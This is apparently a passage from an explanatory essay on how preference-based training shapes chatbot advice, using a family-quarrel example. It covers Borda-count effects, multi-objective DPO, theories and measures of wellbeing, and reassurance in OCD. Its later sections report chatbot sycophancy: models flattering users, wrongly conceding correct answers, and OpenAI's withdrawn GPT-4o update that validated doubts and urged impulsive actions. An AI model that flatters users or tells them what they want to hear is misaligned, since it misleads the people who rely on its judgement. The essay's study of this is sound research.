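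Suppose ten users in the woman's position compare replies A and B, and each chooses the one that is better for them. Seven of them have sisters who treat them badly. Reply A gives each of these users a little more peace than B would, a gain of 1 unit of welfare. The other three have fallen out with their sisters over something small, and reply A prevents a reconciliation, a loss of 10 units each. Reply A gets 70% of the labels, so the reward model scores it higher. But if the chatbot sends A to everyone, total welfare is 23 units lower than if it sends B to everyone (7 × 1 − 3 × 10 = −23).

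Nobody in this example made a mistake or gave in to an impulse. The labels record which reply each person prefers, but not how much depends on it. If the three users had stood to lose only 1 unit each, they would have given the same labels, and sending A to everyone would have raised total welfare by 4. No training method could distinguish the two situations from those labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that relies on comparisons alone, even an unlimited number of them, can always rank replies by their average value to people.

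They also show that standard training ranks replies by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. A reply's score is the share of judges who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies. The reply with the highest score gets the highest reward. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can assign any score to any reply, so it describes an ideal case of ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

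With only two replies, the Borda count is the same as majority rule. With three it can differ. Say that reply C is a curt suggestion to see a therapist. Six of ten judges prefer A to B and B to C, while the other four prefer B to C and C to A:

| Reply | Share preferring it in each comparison | Borda average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
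| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B ranks first, although a majority prefers A to either alternative. Without reply C, A would have ranked first. The ranking of A and B therefore depends partly on which other replies were in the data, which is unrelated to either reply's effect on the woman.

Judges who understand the rule can exploit it. If three of the six who like A claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 55% and A wins. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users or campaigners with a stake in how a chatbot treats some question might have one.

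Pooling works well when the disagreement is only noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context scatters people's judgements in the same way for every reply, as momentary inattention might, standard training ranks replies by average value. Collecting more labels then solves the problem, but it does not help when a minority has much more at stake than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. Training on their labels makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which saves most users a little time but deprives poorer users of information they need to pay for college.

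Developers could instead ask people how much each reply matters to them and average the answers. For the ten users, that would correctly favour B. But the woman's 10 may not mean the same as another user's 10, and people have a reason to exaggerate if they expect larger numbers to count for more. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

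They propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that people disagree about the reply, and a cautious developer can rank replies by the low end of the range. They tested the method on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Ranking by the low end of the range reduced this to 13% and was almost as accurate at judging helpfulness.

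In the sister case, such a model could flag reply A as divisive, but comparisons alone would not show that the three users who dislike A have ten times as much at stake. It would be better to find out which kind of user is asking. A chatbot that sent A to the seven and B to the three would raise total welfare by 7, which no single ranking of the two replies can do.

Even then, the calculation would leave out the sisters. Suppose each of the ten users gains 1 unit from reply A and each user's sister loses 2. Every label would go to A, even though total welfare would fall by 10 units.

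### Training on more than one aim

A developer can also collect separate labels for separate aims instead of a single overall preference. Beikzadeh and colleagues did this for a small chatbot built on the open model Mistral 7B. They turned the survey answers of 150 respondents into patient profiles, or *personas*, and had GPT-5 play the patients. Fifty personas ranked five replies to each of 2,379 posts from mental health forums, separately for each aim. The researchers gave the replies 10, 5, 0, −5 and −10 points according to rank, added up the points and used the highest- and lowest-scoring replies as a training pair. Because the points are equally spaced, this scoring is a Borda count.

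Their main method, *multi-objective direct preference optimisation*, extends DPO to several aims. With two, empathy and safety, it works as follows:

1. Train a reward model on the safety comparisons, so that any reply can receive a safety score.
2. Choose a weight for each aim. Beikzadeh and colleagues used 0.5 for empathy and 0.5 for safety.
3. Take a pair of replies from the empathy comparisons. As in DPO, the chatbot's probabilities imply how far one reply leads the other in reward. Here, that lead stands for the weighted sum of both aims.
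4. Subtract the part of the lead that is due to safety, then divide by the weight on empathy. What remains is the lead in empathy that the chatbot's probabilities imply.
5. Adjust the chatbot until these implied leads fit the empathy labels as well as possible.

In symbols, the fourth step is

implied empathy lead = (β · Δ − w_S · s) / w_E

where Δ is how much training has changed the log-odds of the chosen reply over the rejected one, s is the chosen reply's lead in safety score, w_S and w_E are the weights on safety and empathy, and β is the same penalty setting as in ordinary RLHF.

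For example, suppose 73% of judges find reply A more empathetic than reply B, which gives A a lead of 1, while the safety model scores B higher by 2. With equal weights, A's combined lead is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. If β is 0.5 and the starting model is equally likely to write either reply, the trained chatbot writes A 27% of the time. If it were trained on the empathy labels alone, it would write A 88% of the time.

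Beikzadeh and colleagues compared the resulting model with six others on 600 new posts. The figures are average win rates in head-to-head comparisons, so they show how each model did against the others, not what share of its replies were safe.

| Training method | Empathy win rate | Safety win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Multi-objective DPO on empathy and safety | 77.6% | 62.6% |
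| Both aims combined in a different loss function | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Separate models for each aim, merged afterwards | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Imitation of the most empathetic replies | 20.9% | 44.8% |

Adding safety as a second aim raised the safety win rate by about 15 points and lowered the empathy win rate by 16. The empathy-only model still ranked fourth of the seven for safety, above the Mistral model it started from, so these results don't show that training on empathy makes a chatbot dangerous. But the two-aim methods improved safety more.

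The safety improvement shrank when the researchers added more aims. The two-aim model had beaten the original Mistral model 69.8% to 29.7% in direct comparisons on safety. In a second experiment, models trained on four or five aims plus safety had average safety win rates of 51.8% to 53.7%, against 46.8% for the original model, and the differences were no longer statistically significant. Beikzadeh and colleagues explain that the pressure to improve is spread across more aims. The model trained on all five survey qualities plus safety still had the highest win rate on overall preference, at 74.1%.

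These results depend heavily on simulated patients. GPT-5 played both the personas that supplied the training labels and those that judged the finished models. The test personas came from different survey respondents, but any preferences specific to GPT-5 would affect both stages. High win rates could partly reflect that the chatbot had learned those preferences.

Six licensed clinicians compared the replies of the original model and the most popular trained model for 100 posts. The majority preferred the trained model on every criterion, and a separate study with online raters gave similar results. However, the clinicians barely agreed with one another on individual posts. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two raters, was 0.184 for safety and 0.048 for overall preference, which is close to chance. The simulated judges matched the clinicians' majority on overall preference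 in 70.3% of the cases where it had a clear favourite. But they chose the trained model in every one of those cases, so 70.3% is just how often the clinicians' majority preferred that model. It does not show whether the simulated judges could tell when the original model had written the better reply.

### What expert labels leave open

Expert labels can correct some of the failures that come from training on approval. Clinicians can teach a chatbot to recognise mania, to take an indirect mention of suicide seriously, and to comfort the woman without blaming her sister. They can also catch replies that lay people rate highly for the wrong reasons.

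More comparisons of replies on empathy or safety cannot settle how much each aim should count. In the example above, equal weights favour reply B. If the developers instead put 0.8 on empathy and 0.2 on safety, with the same woman, judges and labels, A's combined lead becomes 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and the trained chatbot writes A 69% of the time. The favoured reply switches from B to A when empathy has two-thirds of the weight.

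Equal weights can also favour one aim over another, because the size of a reward difference depends on how consistently judges choose. If 90% of judges find A more empathetic, A's empathy reward is about 2.2 higher than B's. If 60% of clinicians find B safer, B's safety reward is only about 0.4 higher than A's. With weights of 0.5 each, empathy has more than five times as much influence as safety on this pair because the clinicians agree less, even though the developers meant the two aims to count equally.

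Beikzadeh and colleagues say that safety should be a hard constraint, but in a weighted sum, a large enough gain in empathy can always outweigh a loss of safety. Developers could instead reject every reply below some minimum safety score. They would then have to choose the minimum, and the psychiatrists who gave the same replies a 2 and a 4 might choose quite different ones.

Jafari and colleagues recommend that developers preserve such disagreements in training instead of averaging them away. A chatbot could then learn cautious, engaging and culturally attentive outlooks, each of which some psychiatrist would recognise. But it can send the woman only one reply at a time, so somebody must still choose the outlook and decide whether the sister's interests count. None of the six aims that Beikzadeh and colleagues trained on mentions people outside the conversation, so in practice the sister's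 interests count only where they coincide with the woman's.

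## What wellbeing means and how it is measured

If developers asked what each reply does for the woman's life, instead of asking judges which reply is better, they would need to know what it means for her life to go well. Philosophers use *wellbeing* to mean whatever is good for a person in itself, not merely as a means to something else. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) gives wealth as an example of something that is good only as a means. Theories differ on whether having a sister to talk to is good in itself or only for the pleasure it brings.

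### Three kinds of theory

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), sorts theories of wellbeing into three kinds, and most philosophers still use this division.

*Hedonism* holds that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Much of its appeal is that it is hard to see how anything could benefit people who get no enjoyment from it. For a hedonist, reply A is better for the woman if it leaves her with more pleasure and less pain over her life. Whether A is true matters only through its effects on how she feels.

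The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. For the rest of your life, the machine would give you whatever experiences you most value, such as writing a great novel, and you would believe they were real. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because people want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. A chatbot that permanently and falsely convinced the woman that her whole family took her side would do something similar on a small scale. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure when they value real activities for their own sake, so distrust of the machine may be a useful habit rather than evidence against hedonism. *Well-Being* warns against dismissing hedonism after only a quick look at the case.

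*Desire theories* hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Someone on the machine who wants to write a novel doesn't get what they want, because they never write one. Parfit discusses a version that counts only desires about one's own life. If the woman strongly wants not to be deceived, then on this view deceiving her makes her life worse even if she never finds out.

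Adding up satisfied desires can give a higher total without a better life. Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you wake each morning with an intense desire for another dose, which is always available. The total of satisfied desires rises every day, yet the drug has not improved your life. A chatbot could have the same effect. If the woman's nightly craving for a verdict has a strength of 3, and reply A satisfies it for 100 nights, A scores 300 points, far more than the 50 points for satisfying a wish of strength 50 to be rid of the habit. Parfit prefers to count only *global* desires, which concern a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. This would count her wish to be rid of the habit but not her cravings.

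Parfit also considers the woman who would be grateful for whichever reply she got, and compares how strongly she would feel in each case. If she would be mildly glad of the break but very glad of a reconciliation, the reconciliation is better for her. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, describes a case that challenges this method. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them all and stop missing your old life. If you judge each life by the desires you would have while living it, the new one can count as better for you.

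Knowing the facts doesn't guarantee sensible desires either. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and most wants to count blades of grass. A desire theorist must either accept that counting grass is best for her or judge what is best for her by something besides her desires.

*Objective list theories* hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not people want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, rational activity and being a good parent, and his bad ones include being betrayed, manipulated or deceived. Critics call such theories elitist because they imply that something can be good for people who neither enjoy it nor want it. At the end of the appendix, Parfit suggests a mixed theory that avoids this implication. It holds that what is good for someone is to have things such as knowledge and mutual love while strongly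 wanting them. On this view, neither a reconciliation that the woman dreaded nor her pleasure in a false verdict would do her much good.

The theories often favour the same reply:

| What happens | Pleasure | Desire | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sister has bullied her for years, and A helps her stay away | A | A | A |
| The quarrel was over a careless remark, she misses her sister, and B leads to peace | B | B | B |
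| A leaves her content with a false belief that her sister never cared; B leads to the truth and some lasting sadness | A | B, if she wants the truth more than she wants contentment | B, if the list ranks knowledge above contentment |

The theories agree in the first two rows, so a developer needs facts about the sister but no philosophy. All plausible versions of the theories also agree that the woman's whole life matters, so the fact that she liked a reply at one in the morning does not settle whether it was good for her. The theories disagree in the third row, and a chatbot that tells people what they hope to hear will produce cases like that one.

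### Four questionnaires

Experimenters cannot observe a person's whole life, so they measure wellbeing by asking people about their lives. Anderson and colleagues recommend two established questionnaires for studies of chatbots, the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler. Two others, the WHO-5 and the PHQ-9, come from health care.

On the *Satisfaction with Life Scale*, people rate five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement is "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing" (University of Connecticut, *Satisfaction with Life Scale*, 2024). Totals run from 5 to 35, where 20 is neutral and 31 or more means extremely satisfied. The scale sets no time frame (Carnegie Mellon University, *The Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)*). It comes closest to a global desire theory of wellbeing, since people compare their life with their own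 ideal.

A woman might score 27 because she has a good job and a happy marriage, and the total would not show that she had lost a sister. A few weeks of better or worse advice about one relationship may hardly change the score. A person who has learned to expect little can also score high.

The *WHO-5* (World Health Organization, 2024) is a wellbeing questionnaire covering the last two weeks. People report how much of that time they have felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and how much of it their daily life has held things that interest them. Each answer scores from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time), and the total is multiplied by four to give a score from 0 to 100. A score below 50 suggests poor mental wellbeing and is a reason to look further. For example, a person who answers 2, 1, 3, 1 and 3 scores 40. If they then become calmer and sleep better, and both 1s rise to 3s, they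 score 56.

*Cross-National Validation of the WHO-5 Well-Being Index Within Adolescent Populations* classifies the index as a measure of hedonic wellbeing, and its items mostly concern how people feel. The index would score the woman's calm the same whether it came from making peace with her sister or from believing something false about her.

The *PHQ-9* measures the severity of depression. People rate how often each of nine symptoms, including thoughts of being better off dead, has bothered them over the last two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Totals run from 0 to 27, and scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression.

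A high score is a reason to investigate, not a diagnosis. Mental health professionals interviewed 580 primary-care patients who had completed the questionnaire. Among the 103 who had scored 10 or more, they diagnosed major depression in 36 and another depressive disorder in 34, and found no depressive disorder in 33. A low score is also limited evidence of wellbeing, because someone can have none of the nine symptoms and still be lonely, bored or estranged from family.

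The *PERMA Profiler* covers more of life. It is named after the psychologist Martin Seligman's five components of wellbeing: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this approach with objective list theories. Separate scores can show a trade-off that a single total would hide. For example, Reply A might raise the woman's score for positive emotion but lower her score for relationships. The experimenter would see both changes but would still have to decide whether she was better off.

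All four questionnaires depend on what the woman can and will report about herself. She cannot report that a belief is false if she thinks it is true, and the questionnaires do not collect her sister's view.

### When gains fade

People get used to changes in their lives, which psychologists call *adaptation*. Anderson and colleagues, citing work by Ed Diener, Richard Lucas and Christie Scollon, write that short-term gains in wellbeing may not last. A trial that measures mood the day after a conversation could therefore report a benefit that disappears within a month.

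Scores are harder to interpret after a longer wait. Suppose the woman makes peace with her sister, and her WHO-5 score rises from 40 to 56, then falls to 44 within six months. A hedonist would conclude that most of the benefit had faded. An objective list theorist could answer that she still has her sister and has merely stopped noticing. A desire theorist would say it depends on whether she still wants the relationship. Adaptation can also hide a loss. If she cuts off her sister for good and gets used to it, her score may recover fully even though she has lost a thirty-year friendship.

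### Relief that maintains a problem

Clinicians deal with a sharper version of this conflict in *obsessive-compulsive disorder* (OCD), in which people have unwanted, distressing thoughts and feel driven to do things that ease the anxiety, often including asking for reassurance. A man who fears he hit a cyclist on the drive home may ask his wife, or a chatbot, whether he could have done it without noticing.

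*The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* explains why a kind answer can make matters worse. Reassurance lowers anxiety by making the danger seem smaller and less likely, and by passing some of the responsibility to whoever gives it. The relief is temporary, and the person asks again when the doubt returns. Asking also prevents them from finding out that nothing terrible would have happened if they hadn't asked, which helps to keep the disorder going. *Patterns of reassurance seeking and reassurance-related behaviours in OCD and anxiety disorders* (2013) is more cautious, saying only that reassurance seeking "may be important" in maintaining OCD.

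In the standard psychological treatment, *exposure and response prevention*, patients instead face what they fear and refrain from the act that would relieve them. The man might drive the same road again and not ask anyone about it afterwards. According to *Clinician Maladaptive Anxious Avoidance in the Context of Implementation of Evidence-Based Interventions*, clinicians deliberately provoke distress so that patients can learn that the feared outcome may not happen, or that they can bear it better than they expected. The distress can be considerable. In *Is Morning Exposure Therapy More Successful?*, a pilot study of OCD and agoraphobia, patients spent 90 minutes facing something they had expected to provoke arousal of at least 70 out of 100.

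*Mechanisms of exposure and response prevention in obsessive-compulsive disorder* followed 110 adults through treatment. Their average symptoms stayed the same until just before the first exposure session, then fell significantly. The timing suggests that exposure caused much of the improvement.

In exposure therapy, a clinician who finds the patient's distress hard to watch may make the exercise easier or abandon it. The clinician and patient then both feel better at once, but the patient may leave more convinced that the fear is unbearable. A rater comparing a transcript of that session with one where the exercise went ahead as planned might well prefer the gentler session.

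Which approach looks better can depend on how long an experimenter waits before comparing them. Suppose the man's distress averages 6 out of 10 every day with reassurance, while with exposure it averages 8 for two weeks and 4 thereafter. After two weeks, his daily scores add up to 84 with reassurance and 112 with exposure. The totals are equal at 168 after four weeks, and after eight weeks the total is lower with exposure (280 against 336). If the experimenter instead used only scores from the latest two weeks, the period the WHO-5 covers, exposure would already look better at week four.

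Discomfort is not in itself a sign of benefit, so a developer could not fix a flattering chatbot by rewarding replies that users dislike. *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD* reviewed three studies of peak fear during exposure therapy, and none found a significant link between peak fear and the severity of symptoms just after treatment. *Effect of internet-delivered exposure therapy versus healthy lifestyle promotion* reports a randomised trial of 161 patients with persistent physical symptoms. Exposure did no better than lifestyle advice at reducing the overall burden of symptoms, though it had a small advantage in reducing patients' preoccupation with them.

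### When comfort is what helps

Withholding reassurance can be wrong even in OCD. *Reassuringly Calm?* (2015) concludes that reassurance is the only fix available to people not in treatment, and that warning them it will worsen their anxiety could harm them. A chatbot that refused to answer the man would deny him relief without providing the therapy.

The chatbot could still comfort him. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* distinguishes seeking reassurance, which is meant to reduce a perceived threat, from seeking support. A reply such as "This sounds frightening, and you have got through evenings like it before" offers support without saying what happened to the cyclist.

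For other people, comfort is most of what anyone can offer. Suppose the woman's sister dies before the two have spoken again, and the woman asks whether she should have rung. She can no longer make the call, and she has no feared outcome to test. Telling her that people quarrel with those they love, and that she could not have known, may be true and the kindest thing to say. Her PHQ-9 score might be high for weeks, but clinicians are supposed to rule out normal bereavement before they diagnose depression. Even if the reply does not improve her life a year later, less pain now is a real gain on a hedonist theory, and on a desire theory too if she wants the pain to ease.

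In the original case, with the sister alive, nothing suggests that the woman has OCD, so the clinical evidence applies to her only by analogy. But her nightly question resembles an example from Anderson and colleagues in which a user keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Telling the user once that the other person is probably busy does no harm, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. Whether reply A comforts the woman or keeps her stuck may therefore depend on how many times she has heard it.

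### From wellbeing to an objective

Anderson and colleagues define wellbeing broadly, as how far an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over the longer term, and deliberately commit to no single philosophical theory. This suits research, because researchers can report mood, life satisfaction and relationships side by side. But to turn "optimise wellbeing" into a fine-tuning objective, developers have to choose a theory, a measurement instrument, a *time horizon* (how long after a reply its effects count) and a rule for conflicts between goods, between earlier and later effects, and between people.

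A team that adopts the objective "Maximise users' average WHO-5 score eight weeks after the conversation" has made all four choices. It equates wellbeing largely with feeling good and leaves out most of what happens before week six and after week eight. One user's gain of 20 points can cancel another's loss of 20, and the sister's wellbeing does not count. Another team might maximise life satisfaction after a year and reject any chatbot that raises a user's PHQ-9 score by 5 points, enough to move them up a band. Both teams could truthfully say they were optimising for wellbeing, but the first might train a chatbot that the second would refuse to release.

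## Sycophancy and how training on approval produces it

Reply A tells the woman that she was right to cut off her sister. That reply is supportive if the sister has bullied her for years, but sycophantic if the sister made one careless remark at a funeral, because the situation doesn't warrant that reply.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, trace the word "sycophancy" to the Greek for someone who reveals figs, and note that it traditionally implies calculated insincerity for personal gain. AI researchers mostly define sycophancy by what a model writes, so they don't have to settle the open question of whether a chatbot can be insincere.

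### Factual and social sycophancy

*Factual sycophancy* is agreement with a false claim that the user has made or hinted at, such as that Nice is the capital of France. *Social sycophancy*, a term from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), is unwarranted approval of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A reply can be socially sycophantic even when it disagrees with the user. In one of the paper's examples, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you".

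A researcher can check a chatbot's claim about France in an atlas, but has no such reference for its verdict on a family quarrel. One substitute is to compare the verdict with other people's. Another is to keep the case the same and change only what the user seems to want. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked chatbots to comment on an argument after the user had written either "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". Neither sentence bears on the quality of the argument, so the comments should have been equally favourable. A researcher could test the sister case in a similar way by submitting the quarrel twice, once as each sister would tell it. A chatbot that told both sisters they were right would probably be agreeing with the user in each case.

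The second test needs care, because some of what users write is evidence. If the woman adds that her sister has hit her twice, the reply should change.

Researchers have also measured different behaviors under the name sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with false facts, endorsement of the user's side in a conflict, support for the user's politics, and failure to question the user's framing of a problem. A model could do well on one of these and badly on the rest. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text of the replies identified the kind 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal activations separated the three perfectly from the 14th layer onward. Training that removes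 one kind may therefore leave the others in place, even if all three produce similar replies.

### Comfort, help and collusion

A chatbot can be warm and polite, and can soothe someone, without being sycophantic. Chi and colleagues distinguished soothing someone from endorsing their account. A reply can also endorse a plan, as when a chatbot tells a woman who plans to miss her sister's wedding, "You're right to skip it". The chatbot has good evidence of how she feels, because she has just described it, but it has only her side of the story as evidence for her plan and her beliefs about her sister. It can comfort her while questioning the plan and those beliefs.

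In practice, people don't always distinguish between these. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire for rating sycophancy where there is no right answer. One of its three parts, excitement, is associated with favourable opinions of the AI, while another, obsequiousness, is not. The paper also reports a link between sycophancy and empathy, and warns that the qualities that make an AI seem understanding may also make it sycophantic. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) criticises earlier classifications for overlooking emotional agreement, which is a serious gap for conversations like the woman's.

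Practical help is a harder case. Suppose she asks for help wording a message that tells her sister never to write again. A chatbot that drafts it has given no opinion, yet she may take the help as approval. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often interpreted even "neutral" replies that way. But an adult who asks for help with wording has not asked for the chatbot's opinion, and having to give reasons before every difficult letter would be unbearable. A sensible rule is that the chatbot should not add claims of its own. It can write "Please don't contact me again", but it should not add "after years of your cruelty" if she never mentioned cruelty.

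A sycophantic chatbot's approval can also happen to be correct. If the sister really is a bully, reply A is warranted, even from a chatbot that would have sent it to anybody. A rater who sees only this conversation has no way to tell that the chatbot is sycophantic.

Clinicians use the word *collusion* when a therapist goes along with something that keeps a patient's problem in place. For example, a therapist might agree to hold every session by phone because the patient dreads leaving the house. A therapist can collude without saying anything false or praising anyone, so a test for false agreement would miss it. But accommodation isn't always collusion, since a clinician who lets a delusion pass at the first meeting may be building the trust that later work depends on. The difference is mostly whether the accommodation serves a plan for change, and training that scores one reply at a time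 doesn't reward a chatbot for such a plan. If the woman has heard reply A for thirty nights and nothing else has happened, the reply looks like collusion.

### Raters lean towards agreement

Sharma and colleagues tested five 2023 chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five commented more favourably on texts the user claimed to like. When the user objected to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

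Those models are obsolete, but the same work also examined the preference labels, and those findings remain more relevant. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the human rater's choice from these features. It predicted the choice correctly for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a full reward model trained on the same data.

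Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply a rater chose. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so the preference for agreement was modest.

Raters' bias toward agreement can be stronger when the flattering reply is well written. In another experiment, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and crowdworkers chose between a persuasive reply that agreed and a reply that corrected the user and explained why. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Some of those who chose the agreeing reply were probably fooled by it, since they were judging replies to someone else and had no pride of their own to protect.

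The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the agreeing reply usually scored lower, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time. These figures are close to the worst case, because Sharma and colleagues had selected each agreeing reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. A correction is much more likely to outscore agreement if it comes with an explanation, and the same may be true of a question about how the sister would tell the story.

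Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest two reasons why raters may favor sycophantic replies. A rater may prefer the reply that feels more supportive without sharing the user's view, or may share the view and reward agreement with it. If the second reason matters, people who label replies to their own prompts, as users do when they give a thumbs-up in a chatbot app, should produce more sycophantic reward models than independent raters do. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and have not tested it.

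### How optimisation enlarges the lean

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5) = 0.405. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, the best chatbot under the RLHF objective writes them at odds of exp(0.405/β) to 1:

| β | Odds of A against B | Share of replies that are A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
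| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

With β at 0.1, fewer than 2 users in 100 receive B, although 40 raters in 100 preferred it. Even if only 56% of raters preferred A, a preference of the size Sharma and colleagues found for the strongest features, the model would produce A 92% of the time.

The result also depends on how often the starting model writes A. Training with β at 0.1 raises that rate from 10% to 86%, but from 0.1% to only 5%.

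Some developers instead have the chatbot draft several replies and send the one the reward model scores highest, a method called *best-of-N sampling*. The size of the difference in scores hardly matters with this method. If every version of A outscores every version of B, however slightly, and the chatbot drafts each equally often, choosing the best of four drafts gives A 94% of the time.

Real chatbots can agree or disagree in countless ways, and Shapira and colleagues worked out what happens in general. Let p be the share of the starting model's replies that agree with the user. For every reply, take exp(r/β), where r is its reward. Let M₁ be the average of this quantity over agreeing replies and M₀ its average over the others. Then

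change in share that agrees = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / (p·M₁ + (1 − p)·M₀)

Training makes agreement more common exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. If β is large, training changes the model only slightly, and M₁ is larger when agreeing replies have the higher average reward. If β is small, a few replies with exceptionally high reward can largely determine which is larger.

For example, suppose the starting model agrees with the woman half the time. Every reply that questions her account gets a reward of 0.2. Nine in ten agreeing replies get 0, and the other tenth, which are unusually moving, get 1. Agreeing replies average only 0.1, so the reward model seems to favour questioning her. With β at 1, training reduces agreement from 50% to 49%. With β at 0.1, it raises agreement to 99.7%, nearly all of it in the moving style. A developer who checked only the average rewards would have expected agreement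 to fall.

Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user had either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first answer. For each question, they generated and scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As the researchers picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets of drafts, agreement became more common on these prompts and less common on the rest. One chatbot was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

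Optimisation does not always increase sycophancy. On most of these prompts, it pushed towards the correct answer. Sharma and colleagues also found mixed results in 2023. Some forms of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, while best-of-N sampling reduced others. They also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or imitation had contributed. All these results concern questions with known answers. The bias towards sycophancy may be larger when a rater can't look anything up, as with a quarrel between sisters, but the experiments did not test this.

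*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because the fault lies in asking which reply is better. More labels of the same kind would not help, since they would only measure the 60% more precisely. But labels from raters who had heard from both sisters might help, because those raters might well prefer B. Sharma and colleagues also got less sycophantic results from the existing Claude 2 reward model by adding a user request for truthful answers to each conversation.

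A comparison with an ideal judge suggests how much a better reward model could reduce sycophancy. The Claude 2 reward model chose from 4,096 drafts by a model instructed to be sycophantic, and it picked a sycophantic reply for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. A judge that always favoured the truth would have picked one for about 25%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that OpenAI withdrew within days shows how these pressures can combine in a product. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong and changed the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

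OpenAI describes replies that not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A user in the woman's position could have received all of these in one evening.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer, later account on 2 May, it added that the update had changed how the model used memory and newer data, besides introducing the reward signal from thumbs ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. As with the weights on empathy and safety, a modest shift in the balance of reward signals can unintentionally change which reply scores highest.

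OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time. The thumbs ratings are therefore a likely but unproven cause.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests, including those of the model's behaviour, had good results, and users in the A/B test reacted well. But some of the expert testers who spend time chatting with each new model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o before, but the testers did not name it as the problem, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' reactions, and later said this was the wrong decision.

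The users' approval was not independent evidence, because similar approval had helped to train the model. A version that had become better at winning thumbs-up would do well in a test that counted them. The testers' unease, however, did not come from that kind of feedback.

OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and will block a launch over behaviour problems, even if the A/B results look good. It also promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". That measure would help detect flattery that users tire of within weeks, but it would miss the problem if a woman remained satisfied for years with a false account of her sister.

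### What approval does in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral on three sets of prompts. For each model they calculated the share of replies that approved of the user's action, leaving out replies that took no clear position.
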